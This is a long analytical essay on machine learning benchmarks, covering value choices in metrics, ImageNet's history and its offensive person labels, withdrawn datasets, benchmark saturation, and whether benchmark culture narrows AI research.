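"Better method" has several dimensions too, including accuracy, cost, speed and how little data a method needs. Phillips-Brown considers the objection that the searcher's purpose can fix the weight of each dimension, and grants that it sometimes may. A hospital choosing a program for one scanner might be able to say exactly how much accuracy it would trade for speed. A benchmark shared by thousands of researchers has no such single purpose, so its organisers must choose the weights, and they are still choosing when they score only accuracy and give everything else a weight of zero.

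### Separating acceptable influence from unacceptable

If values influence the choice of benchmark, it matters which influences are acceptable. In *Values, Bias and Replicability*, Sikorski (2024) warns that anyone who lets social values help justify scientific claims will also have to accept bias towards funders' interests. A company could then defend choosing a benchmark that makes its model look good by saying that it values its shareholders' welfare.

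*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* sorts the proposed ways of drawing the line into five kinds. They can be tried on a simple case, a leaderboard that leaves electricity out of its score:

| Approach | What decides whether an influence is acceptable | Applied to the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Axiological | The value itself | Leaving electricity out is wrong if protecting the environment is a value the field should serve |
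| Consequentialist | The results | It is acceptable if the resulting systems do more good than harm |
| Functionalist | The role the value plays | It is acceptable unless someone did it to guarantee a particular winner |
| Coordinative | Agreement with others' expectations | It is acceptable if it follows standards that users know and rely on |
| Systemic | The social arrangements around the research | It is acceptable if the people affected had a fair say in the standard |

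Each of these rules has a problem. People disagree about values, so an axiological rule needs a way to settle whose values count. Engineers often favour a consequentialist rule that permits any influence as long as performance stays high. But if accuracy is the measure of performance, ranking by accuracy will always satisfy that rule. A coordinative rule has a similar problem with a famous benchmark, because the benchmark's popularity creates the expectations it then meets. The functionalist rule works best against deliberate rigging, and a systemic rule requires institutions that mostly do not exist yet.

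The survey itself proposes that any such rule should lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose in a particular setting. It adapts this idea from the philosopher Wendy Parker's work on scientific models. A model has to suit its users, their methods and the circumstances, as well as its subject matter. A diagnostic program with excellent scores may still fail in a hospital where doctors trust it too much or too little. Equal outcomes across groups may be a sensible aim in some settings and a bad one in medicine, where some diseases affect some groups more than others.

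This works well for a test built around a job, such as grading scans for eye disease, because one can ask the clinic what it needs. It helps less with a general benchmark like ImageNet, whose users range from companies sorting holiday photographs to researchers with no application in mind.

Phillips-Brown's idea of neutrality provides a more modest check. A ranking is neutral only if no value outside its stated aim affects the order. In 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion because its search engine favoured Google's own shopping service for reasons unrelated to relevance. One can check a leaderboard in the same way, for instance by asking whether its operator favours companies that pay it. A leaderboard that passed would be fair to its entrants, but the check takes the stated aim as given. A contest in accuracy could therefore pass even if its organiser had no good reason for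 leaving out electricity use.

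## How the choices become hard to see

ImageNet's builders published how they picked the categories, how many votes a picture needed and why they dropped the hierarchical error. Yet a student can download the dataset, train a model and report a score without reading any of this, and may never ask why the score leaves out the electricity used. Several ordinary research habits make such choices easy to overlook, even when they are published.

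### A dataset becomes infrastructure

In science studies, infrastructure means a shared resource that others build on and seldom notice while it works. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) is an influential account of infrastructure based on a system that failed. In the early 1990s, computer scientists built the Worm Community System so that about 1,400 biologists could share gene maps, notes and a newsletter about a tiny worm. Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and spoke to more than 100 biologists. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many used the new World Wide Web instead.

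Star and Ruhleder concluded that it is better to ask when something is infrastructure than what infrastructure is. Water pipes are part of the background for a cook and the job itself for a plumber. The worm software had all the right parts, but for most biologists it never became part of the day's work. They list eight features of things that do, and ImageNet has all of them:

| Feature | What it means | ImageNet |
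|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other tools | Most major machine learning packages offer a convenient way to test on it |
| Transparency | Users need not assemble it afresh for each task | Images, labels and scoring rule come ready to use |
| Reach | It extends beyond one event or site | Laboratories went on using it after the contest ended in 2017 |
| Membership | Newcomers learn to take it for granted | Experienced researchers know a good score when they see one |
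| Conventions | It shapes habits and habits shape it | Papers report top-1 accuracy |
| Standards | It connects to other tools in a fixed way | One label per image from a fixed list of 1,000 |
| Installed base | It inherits the limits of what came before | WordNet's nouns and the results of web searches |
| Breakdown | People notice it when it fails | Its labels for people caused a scandal in 2019 |

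In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to machine learning datasets in general. They point out that a dataset fixes which categories a model can learn and often how its success is measured. A famous dataset also sets research agendas, and its influence reaches companies because researchers move between universities and industry. They compare such datasets to the fruit fly, which biologists study partly because it is cheap and easy to keep. The comparison also suggests a limit to the worry, since geneticists use flies every day without forgetting that flies differ from other animals.

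Denton and colleagues call a dataset "naturalized" when it supports everyday work so reliably that people lose track of how its builders made it and start to treat it as a neutral scientific object. As evidence, they cite textbooks that barely discuss data and papers that say little about data collection. Their account is plausible, but it comes from a short research proposal, and they did not ask any ImageNet users what they knew about the dataset.

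ImageNet's place was once in doubt. According to *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), senior colleagues at Princeton advised Fei-Fei Li against the project, and reviewers turned down her applications for federal money. Her team presented the dataset in 2009 with a poster in a corner of a Miami Beach conference centre, where they handed out pens and keyrings. They started the contest because few people were using the data. After AlexNet won it, startup founders called ImageNet the "de-facto image dataset for new algorithms".

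Hanna and colleagues infer that AI could have developed in many other ways. Their history shows that ImageNet might easily have failed. It is less clear whether research would then have taken a different direction, because network designs ranked in the same order in the ImageNot experiment, which used very different pictures.

### A score becomes an ability

A dataset is even easier to forget when people name an ability instead. If they say "the model understands language" rather than "the model gets 90% on these eight sets of English sentences," readers are less likely to ask about the sentences.

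*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms include a hall of very light things and a room for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "general" ability have the same problem, since each contains a limited and rather haphazard collection.

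Raji and colleagues' main example from language research is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions and started from 30 proposals. They removed some because of licences or awkward file formats, and others because models already did too well on them. Raji and colleagues count eight tasks in the result, all in English: two about single sentences, two about whether sentences are similar, and four about whether one statement follows from another. No theory of language understanding guided the selection, which left out, for example, much of how people work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

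A claim can become much broader between such a list and a press release. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". GLUE's name makes this broadening easier, because anyone who spells it out repeats the claim that it measures general language understanding.

ImageNet's reputation grew in a similar way. Li described the project as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", but 45% of the pictures in the 2011 version came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Other researchers found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures, even for a word like "spice".

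Raji and colleagues don't deny that these benchmarks are useful, but they think no dataset could measure a general ability. That claim is stronger than their examples support. A driving test covers only a few streets on one afternoon, yet an examiner can still learn something from it about how a person would drive on other streets. Researchers can measure how much a score reveals about other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues and Fang and colleagues did so for ImageNet, and the benefit of a higher score was much clearer on web photographs than on images such as eye scans. Such work cannot justify concluding, without further checks, that a model has "understanding" because it does well on a collection of tasks.

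### Old data for new purposes

Koch and colleagues measured how often researchers borrow datasets from other tasks, and found that they often test on data collected for another purpose. These researchers may know little about the data's history, even if they know its contents well.

Two popular tests in the UCI repository were *Iris*, a table of flower measurements, and a list of edible and poisonous mushrooms. In 2012 the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff complained that "legions" of researchers had chased the best iris or mushroom classifier without any visible effect on botany or mycology. She also pointed out that the scores left out how bad a mistake was, which depended on the data's original purpose. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, whereas somebody about to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. A researcher who averages accuracy over both datasets counts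 a mislabelled flower and a poisonous mushroom labelled edible as equal errors.

Data about people can also be used just as far from its original setting. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers make and use datasets, discusses the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset. The historian Joanna Radin has traced how this dataset reached the UCI repository. Someone can compare two classifiers on it using only the columns of numbers, without considering who the people were or why they were measured.

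Warnings about a dataset don't always reach the people who use it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that the website for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs, gained a disclaimer about the collection's possible lack of representation. A researcher who had already downloaded the photographs, or who got them from a colleague, would have no particular reason to visit the website and read it. The paper also notes that many dataset creators ask for non-commercial use only, but cannot enforce this once someone else has a copy.

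### The routine of beating the best score

Repeated use of a benchmark can also end an argument without resolving it. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, suggests that benchmarks calm a quarrelsome field by giving researchers something to do other than argue about theory. He calls this "normalizing research", after Kuhn's "normal science", and compares it to a case from the historian Theodore Porter. US Army engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis because politicians and other agencies challenged their judgment and a calculation was easier to defend, not because they naturally liked numbers.

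In machine learning, the calculation also became enjoyable. Mark Liberman likened the constant cycle of training and testing to a gambling game and called it "addictive". Someone who gets a clear result every hour has little reason to ask whether the benchmark is the right one.

GLUE's overall score is the plain average of its task scores, a choice Campolo calls somewhat arbitrary. A linguist might well think that drawing inferences matters more than spotting a paraphrase. But a team that wants the top place has to accept equal weights, and as more teams enter, those weights look more like part of the task and people can stop discussing them.

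Campolo also suggests that machine learning's idea of progress depends on the present. In 1787 an author could write about the "present state of the art of navigation". Machine learning researchers have dropped the word "present", but they still compare each new result with today's best score and expect the next paper to improve on it slightly. Nobody has to say where these improvements are leading. Campolo acknowledges that hopes for artificial general intelligence look further ahead and fit uneasily with this routine.

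He presents both ideas as hypotheses, and the evidence so far is a handful of historical examples. Kuhn thought steady progress needs shared standards, so he would have found much of this healthy. The harm depends on whether people can revisit the standards when they have a reason to.

### Harder tests of the same kind

One natural time to reconsider a benchmark is when it becomes saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. They drew candidates from 61 reports by large developers and from widely cited papers, then added some to cover missing types of test.

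They compare the best score on each benchmark, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. If the test has $n$ questions, their index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}.$$

$R$ is the gap between the two models divided by an estimate of the noise in that gap. When the gap is small compared with the noise, $S$ is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if $S$ is at least 0.7 and very highly saturated if it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

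The count depends heavily on the choice to divide by $\sqrt{n}$, where standard statistics would divide by $n$. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model gets 95% and the fifth gets 94%. The index as defined is 0.91, which is very high saturation. With $n$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$, it is about 0.0001, which is in the lowest category. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. They report that switching to $n$ left only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same category out of five, although most moved to a neighbouring one and the order of the benchmarks stayed similar. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

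It also tested some popular remedies. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs secret. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice did not help either. Larger tests were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, in which more questions mean less noise. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but in a simple comparison by age the trend was modest and not statistically significant.

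Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news if the test was valid and models have mastered the task. It can also expose a fault in the benchmark. They cite OpenAI's finding that many of the problems models kept failing in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions.

The usual response, however, is to write a harder test that leaves room for scores to rise. SuperGLUE broadened the kinds of task by adding question answering and working out what a pronoun refers to, but it kept English text, a leaderboard with one overall score and the aim of measuring general-purpose language understanding. MMLU-Pro and each new year's AIME problems are even more like the tests they follow. In all these cases, the old scores had become useless for ranking models, and the designers could fix that without asking what the ranking left out.

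Akhtar and colleagues mostly recommend ways to keep a test useful for longer, such as more questions, harder questions and regular updates. A benchmark that followed this advice could distinguish stronger models from weaker ones for years and still give no credit for using less electricity. They also recommend using several complementary metrics and setting rules for retiring old tests. They did not examine whether new benchmarks keep the assumptions of the ones they replace, and nobody seems to have counted how often they do. The tests of AI agents that companies began to highlight in 2025 set a new kind of task, which suggests that keeping old assumptions is at most a tendency.

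### When the choices come back into view

People notice infrastructure when it fails. The best-known failure of this kind in machine learning concerned a part of ImageNet that most researchers never used. The ImageNet contest's 1,000 classes left out the database's "person" branch, so it seldom came up at technical conferences. Crawford and Paglen, in *Excavating AI* (2019), examined that branch and counted 2,833 subcategories. Some were harmless, such as "grandfather". But a child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser", a man drinking beer was labeled "alcoholic", and many labels were racist or sexist slurs. *Automating Ambiguity* puts the number of potentially offensive categories at 1,593 of 2,832.

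ImageNet inherited its labels for people, including "kleptomaniac", from WordNet. Its builders carried over a list that worked well for birds and boats, so nobody had to decide whether a photograph of a stranger could show that the person was a kleptomaniac.

Crawford, a researcher on the politics of AI, and Paglen, an artist, then trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, which labelled photographs that visitors uploaded. Hanna and colleagues report that it labelled a *Guardian* journalist with an ethnic slur. The people being labelled objected to the categories within moments of seeing them, though researchers had worked with them for a decade. This fits Star and Ruhleder's point that the same thing can be background for one person and an obstacle for another.

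The demonstration was deliberately one-sided. A model trained only on these categories must assign one of them to every face, and people who train models on the contest data never use these categories. The demonstration showed what the database contained, but it reveals little about how ordinary image classifiers behave. ImageNet's team had begun to act before the essay appeared. In January 2019, about 1.2 million pictures of people became unavailable, with a notice that the website was under maintenance. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that the person categories have since changed.

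Public scandals like this one are a reasonable way to find offensive or intrusive data, but a poor way to find out what a metric ignores. Someone given an insulting label can take a screenshot of it. But a researcher whose method lost because the contest gave everyone a million training images has only a low score, which looks the same as a bad method's score.

### Withdrawn and still in use

Several other datasets disappeared at about the same time. In June 2019 Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which held surveillance footage from eight campus cameras. The people filmed had not agreed to appear in it. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, which held about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, including journalists and critics of surveillance. Both removals followed research by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and a report in the *Financial Times*. Microsoft explained that "the research challenge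 is over", without admitting any fault in the data.

*Large image datasets* (2020), an audit by Vinay Uday Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, found that 80 Million Tiny Images, another collection based on WordNet, also labeled pictures with slurs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the collection later that year.

Researchers kept using the datasets after they were withdrawn. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* found MS-Celeb-1M still available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), by Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, cites a study by Kenny Peng and colleagues, which found that published papers had used DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images hundreds of times after their retraction. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes how people altered withdrawn datasets during the pandemic, adding masks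 to the faces to improve face recognition. A researcher who downloads an altered version may not learn that the original was withdrawn, or why.

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub using the dataset in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the count depends on the search method. A direct search of GitHub found no such projects, and the four appeared only through Google. Neither figure includes private use by companies.

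Removing a dataset can make the choices behind it harder to see. Crawford and Paglen point out that models trained on the missing pictures remain in use, while outsiders can no longer trace a model's faults to its data. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* adds that associations learned from such images can persist in later applications. For this reason, *Multimodal datasets* calls retraction "the path of least resistance" and asks the makers of LAION-400M to keep it open to researchers under a stricter licence. *Large image datasets* likewise credits ImageNet for allowing examination at all, unlike companies' secret collections.

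That is a good argument for keeping the evidence, but it is less comforting to a person who never agreed to be part of that evidence. Limiting access to approved auditors might serve both interests. Crawford and Paglen leave the details of any such arrangement to future work.

### Known flaws and shared habits

Researchers have complained about benchmarks in public for thirty years, so it may seem odd to call these choices hard to see. In 1995 Lorenza Saitta criticised benchmarks for letting people publish "dull papers" about tiny improvements. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed in 2011 that pictures of the same kind of object look recognisably different from one dataset to another. Wagstaff's attack followed a year later. ImageNet's organisers openly discussed what they had given up in annotation to make the dataset so large, and much of the evidence against it comes from people who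 work with it.

The objection is right that the choices are no secret, so it would be too strong to say that the field is blind to them. But researchers can still decide to run a test without thinking about choices that are described in print, just as most people who type on a QWERTY keyboard could find out why the letters are in that order but have never needed to.

People also keep using benchmarks with known flaws. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks from a sample meant to reflect current practice, and 40 had documented problems, such as wrong answers, test questions that had leaked into training data, or an imbalance of languages or groups. This list of problems is broad, and some of them may hardly affect a ranking. The study also doesn't show why people keep using these benchmarks.

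One possible reason is that nobody can profitably leave alone. Suppose a researcher gains $q$ from a benchmark's own quality and up to $c$ from being able to compare results with everyone else who uses it. If a share $p$ of the field already uses a better benchmark, moving to it pays when

$$q_{\text{new}} + cp > q_{\text{old}} + c(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}}{2c}.$$

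If the new benchmark has quality 2, the old one has quality 1, and $c = 5$, the threshold is 40%. When everyone uses the old benchmark, each researcher gets 6, and a researcher who switches alone gets 2. If they all switched, each would get 7. The field could still keep using the old benchmark, even if everyone knew the new one was better.

Bernard Koch describes authors who know of a more suitable dataset but need a recognised one to satisfy reviewers, which fits this model well. The model is harder to square with the fact that authors can often report results on two benchmarks, which takes some extra work but keeps the comparison. Computer vision also moved from PASCAL VOC to ImageNet, and language research from GLUE to SuperGLUE. Large companies can evidently act alone, since most of the benchmarks they highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one company's announcements. If there is a trap,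 it probably constrains a doctoral student more than it constrains Google.

A simpler explanation is that researchers keep a flawed benchmark because they think the flaw does little harm, and ImageNot gives this view some support for the ranking of image classifiers. A leading conference could test the two explanations by telling reviewers to accept a less familiar dataset whenever authors justified it, though nobody appears to have tried this. Researchers who felt trapped would start to switch, while those who were content with the old benchmark would keep using it.

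## What concentration costs and what might change it

According to *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a University of Chicago summary of his research, Bernard Koch argues that evaluation steers future work as well as judging finished work, because what researchers publish and promote affects where a science goes next. An idea that scores badly on today's benchmarks attracts less money and fewer students, and researchers may abandon it before faster computers or more data could have shown its worth. Critics consider this a serious drawback of judging a field by a few benchmarks, but it is hard to prove because nobody can examine research that never took place.

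### One approach takes off

Koch and Peterson looked for signs of narrowing in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords from five approaches to AI. For each approach, they estimated how fast new papers were appearing and when that rate changed. From 2013, the year after AlexNet's win, papers on deep learning multiplied, while papers on the other approaches did not.

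They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, and write that the other approaches "effectively faded away". Their data show a milder decline. They acknowledge in a footnote that researchers kept publishing about the older approaches at a roughly constant rate while the field grew exponentially. The older approaches kept their following but attracted few of the newcomers, so their share of the field shrank. In a field that grows by 20% a year, a method with steady output loses half its share in about four years.

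Keyword counts at 14 conferences also miss work that moved elsewhere, such as to statistics journals. Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists and academics still use the older tools, especially where training a deep network is impractical.

They blame benchmarks for part of the change. If a paper needs a state-of-the-art score, the safest career choice is to take the current best method and improve it slightly. But they also point to hardware, data and money. Other kinds of model could not make as much use of graphics processors and huge datasets. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government, and a strategy whose results improve predictably with spending suits a large company. Counting papers cannot show how much each of these causes contributed.

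### A harmful narrowing or a good choice

A field loses little when it drops a worse method. The leading language models are now neural networks, and so is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and earned John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize in 2024. Koch and Peterson consider it "unanswerable" whether monocultures build knowledge better or worse than exploratory science. But they point out that AlphaFold lets biologists predict a protein's final shape without bringing them any closer to understanding how it folds.

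A simple calculation shows how lopsided a sensible field could be. Suppose a share $s$ of all research effort goes to the leading method and the rest to alternatives, with diminishing returns in both, so that the total value is

$$a\sqrt{s} + b\sqrt{1-s}.$$

This is greatest when $s/(1-s) = a^2/b^2$. If the leading method is three times as productive ($a=3$, $b=1$), it should get 90% of the effort. A better method can therefore justify heavy but not complete concentration.

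Suppose that researchers who work on alternatives receive only a third of the value they create, because most of it comes later and goes to other people. Researchers will join the leading method until the average reward is the same for both, which leaves the alternatives with 1/82, or about 1.2%, of the effort. The harm comes from the gap between 10% and 1.2%. Nobody knows the real value of $b$, so publication counts alone can't show whether machine learning has such a gap.

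In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) give reasons to expect the field to narrow. They cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even though everyone would benefit from more variety. They also describe three benefits of variety. It gives people something to switch to if the dominant technology turns out to have a serious defect. It helps users, such as schools, that have too little data for methods that need a lot of it. And it provides material for new methods, which often combine old ones, as AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with a traditional technique for searching through possible moves.

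### Have the topics narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues sorted AI preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, by topic. They found that topic diversity had stagnated but not declined in recent years. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, ethical and social questions, and applications in fields such as health.

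Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) studied a longer period in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, using a statistical model to divide 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. The Gini coefficient of the topics' shares, which measures how unequal they are, fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the growing dominance of deep learning might explain the rise.

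Research became more evenly distributed over topics during the 1990s and 2000s, even as benchmarks spread through the field. If benchmarks narrow research, they seem to do so only in combination with other factors, perhaps the hardware and large datasets that let one approach pull ahead. Koch and Peterson's history fits this timing, since they describe several families of methods competing on fairly equal terms before 2012.

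Evidence on more recent years is mixed, partly because the studies count different things. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers per topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics belong to computer vision, and the five that shrank most all belong to machine learning. Those five include classical inference, the theory of fairness and, despite deep learning's success, the training of deep networks.

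*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much the vocabulary of papers differs within a discipline. This diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics after 2022, whereas the paper describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI. Such measures can be distorted by stock phrases, and much of the apparent fall in diversity in the health and life sciences disappeared when the researchers removed 105 of these phrases.

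*Paper Espresso* (2026) points the other way. It tracks the variety of topics each month by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$. The result has stayed near 7.9 bits, about what one would get from 240 equally common topics, and new topics keep appearing. Yet the five largest topics cover over 56% of the papers once similar labels are merged. A field can look varied under fine labels and concentrated under broad ones.

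None of these topic counts directly tests the monoculture claim, which is about methods. A thousand papers that apply neural networks to a thousand different problems would look diverse by topic even though they all use the same method.

### Ideas that find their use later

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, borrow the term "exaptation" from evolutionary biology to describe what a field might lose. In exaptation, a trait that evolved for one function later serves another. For example, some jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals became bones of the middle ear. Ideas can also be put to new uses. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and some sixty years later Einstein needed it for general relativity.

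An idea can find a second use only if somebody keeps developing it in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making it harder for ideas to survive while they score poorly. Their clearest example is neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the time, so most researchers switched to them, while a small group kept working on neural networks, which later came to dominate the field.

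This case is less damaging to benchmarks than it looks. The scores probably showed correctly which method worked better on the computers and data of the day. Koch and Peterson say AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, but about 6,000 times as many adjustable parameters. If they are right, neural networks in 2000 mainly lacked computing power and data, which more researchers could not easily have supplied. A larger community might have thought of using graphics processors sooner, but several years before 2012 Andrew Ng and his students had already shown that this worked.

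Neural networks had also fared badly under the older system of expert opinion. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book attacking perceptrons, the simple networks of the time, with a proof that they could not solve a certain class of easy problems. Koch and Peterson describe the approach as "dead for decades" afterwards, though no benchmark was involved. By contrast, a contest score in 2012 took about two years to persuade many people who had dismissed neural networks.

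Machine translation is a better example of delay. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco published an early neural approach in 1997, but systems based on word and phrase statistics led the field until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks "eventually validated" neural translation, but they object that a new approach had to match, almost at the first attempt, rivals that had years of tuning and purpose-built software. That is a real disadvantage, but nobody has estimated how much of the seventeen-year delay it explains and how much was spent waiting for hardware.

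Another of their examples partly counts against their argument. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, which accepted it anyway.

All these ideas survived, so they are limited evidence about ideas that did not. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential. The comparison is a good reason to preserve some variety, but it doesn't settle how much, because researchers can't spend the same time maintaining a weak method and improving a strong one.

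Researchers in machine translation developed attention, a way for a network to give more weight to the relevant parts of a text. It became the basis of the transformer and then of a new version of AlphaFold. Lotfi and colleagues credit a community of language researchers that had kept its own problems and standards for decades. But Kenneth Church and Joel Hestness recall that by the early 2000s nearly every paper in that community reported an evaluation. The example suggests that a field gains from having several communities with different benchmarks, but it is little evidence about working without any.

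That kind of separation may be disappearing. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compares abstracts from three leading conferences. ICLR, which pioneers of deep learning founded, was the most specialised, and the topics at the older ICML and NeurIPS have grown steadily more like those at ICLR. Lotfi and colleagues cite mathematical models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which closely connected groups of scientists agree sooner, but loosely connected groups are more likely to agree on the right answer.

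### Safety without an answer key

Lotfi and colleagues think the drawbacks of relying on a few benchmarks will grow as researchers turn from making AI systems capable to making them safe, interpretable (open to human understanding) and aligned with human values. Whether a photograph contains a bird is a matter of fact, and the rules of Go are fixed, but people dispute and revise the standards for alignment, so somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer. If the field adopts a convenient measure too early, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, researchers may spend years raising scores on it without making systems safer.

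They call this a difference in kind from earlier benchmarks. Judging by ImageNet, it is at least partly one of degree, since even the team that recently relabelled its pictures could not settle in advance what every label meant. Some safety questions also have fairly plain answers, such as whether a program deleted a file its user had told it to keep. The worry applies best to broad words like "aligned", for which people have no agreed test and little experience of whether high scores predict good behaviour in use.

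Lotfi and colleagues discuss the objection that safety needs more rigorous measurement. They agree that researchers should develop safety metrics, and object only to using those metrics to decide which work deserves support before anyone has checked what they track. This seems right, but researchers can hardly find out whether a metric tracks safety without using it for a while.

So far there is little sign that benchmarks are crowding out safety research. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists safety among the growing areas of AI research. Lotfi and colleagues themselves mention prizes, government institutes and company teams devoted to safety. But growth in the number of papers does not show how much of that research explores new ideas rather than raising scores on existing tests.

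### Hardt's defence

Moritz Hardt opens an essay defending benchmarks, written for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, by listing the charges against them: they narrow research, reward gaming, perpetuate social biases, exploit poorly paid annotators and favour large companies. "All of this is true," he writes, but he argues that benchmarks have nevertheless ranked models reliably.

A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the ranking of models often stays much the same. Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, appears in more than 15,000 papers. Relying so heavily on so little data is less reckless than it looks, because popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. The ImageNot experiment also reproduced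 ImageNet's order with very different pictures.

This is strong evidence against the view that the field's celebrated advances were accidents of one dataset. It does not address the criticism about abandoned ideas, because a ranking covers only methods that somebody developed far enough to enter. If a promising approach lost its funding in 2005, every later ranking could be perfectly reliable and still leave it out.

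Hardt also thinks that benchmarks are becoming less reliable for language models, partly because the models' training data differ and the benchmarks combine many tasks. Another reason is that as models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own output. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

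*Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench as a remedy for untrustworthy scores. A community would run the tests under supervision, keep the questions sealed, replace them regularly and publish them only after a delay. This would make it harder for a developer to train on the answers or report only its best results. PeerBench is not designed to reduce concentration, and could increase it if a single trusted test drew attention away from the others.

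### Reporting cost beside accuracy

DARPA reshaped the field in the 1980s by tying its grants to a new form of evaluation. Most current proposals have no such control over funding and rely on persuading reviewers, conferences and companies.

Publishing the resources each method uses next to its accuracy would give researchers a reason to develop more efficient methods and would show a trade-off that accuracy tables hide. Lotfi and colleagues do not extend their concerns about benchmarks to energy use and speed, because people can measure both directly. The closest thing to evidence that such reporting works is Koch and Peterson's claim that the learning curve encouraged methods that learn from little data, but they do not measure the effect.

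A leaderboard that ranks by both qualities needs an exchange rate between them. Suppose method A is 90% accurate and costs $1,000 to train, while method B is 88% accurate and costs $10. One could subtract a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in cost above one dollar:

| Points subtracted per tenfold increase | Method A | Method B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | A |
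| 0.5 | 88.5 | 87.5 | A |
| 1 | 87.0 | 87.0 | Tie |
| 2 | 84.0 | 86.0 | B |

No experiment can show which row is correct. Organisers could avoid choosing one by listing every method that no rival beats on both accuracy and resource use, which would keep both A and B. They would still have to decide how to measure resource use. Measuring it in money favours companies that own their chips, while counting only the electricity used in training leaves out what a popular model uses after training. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate that generating a single image takes about as much electricity as fully charging a phone.

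### Credit for datasets

Prizes, grants and publications for people who build datasets would raise the standing of work that earns little credit now. NeurIPS already gives some of this credit through a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues published their study of concentration in the track's first volume, in 2021. No one seems to have studied whether the track has spread research over more datasets.

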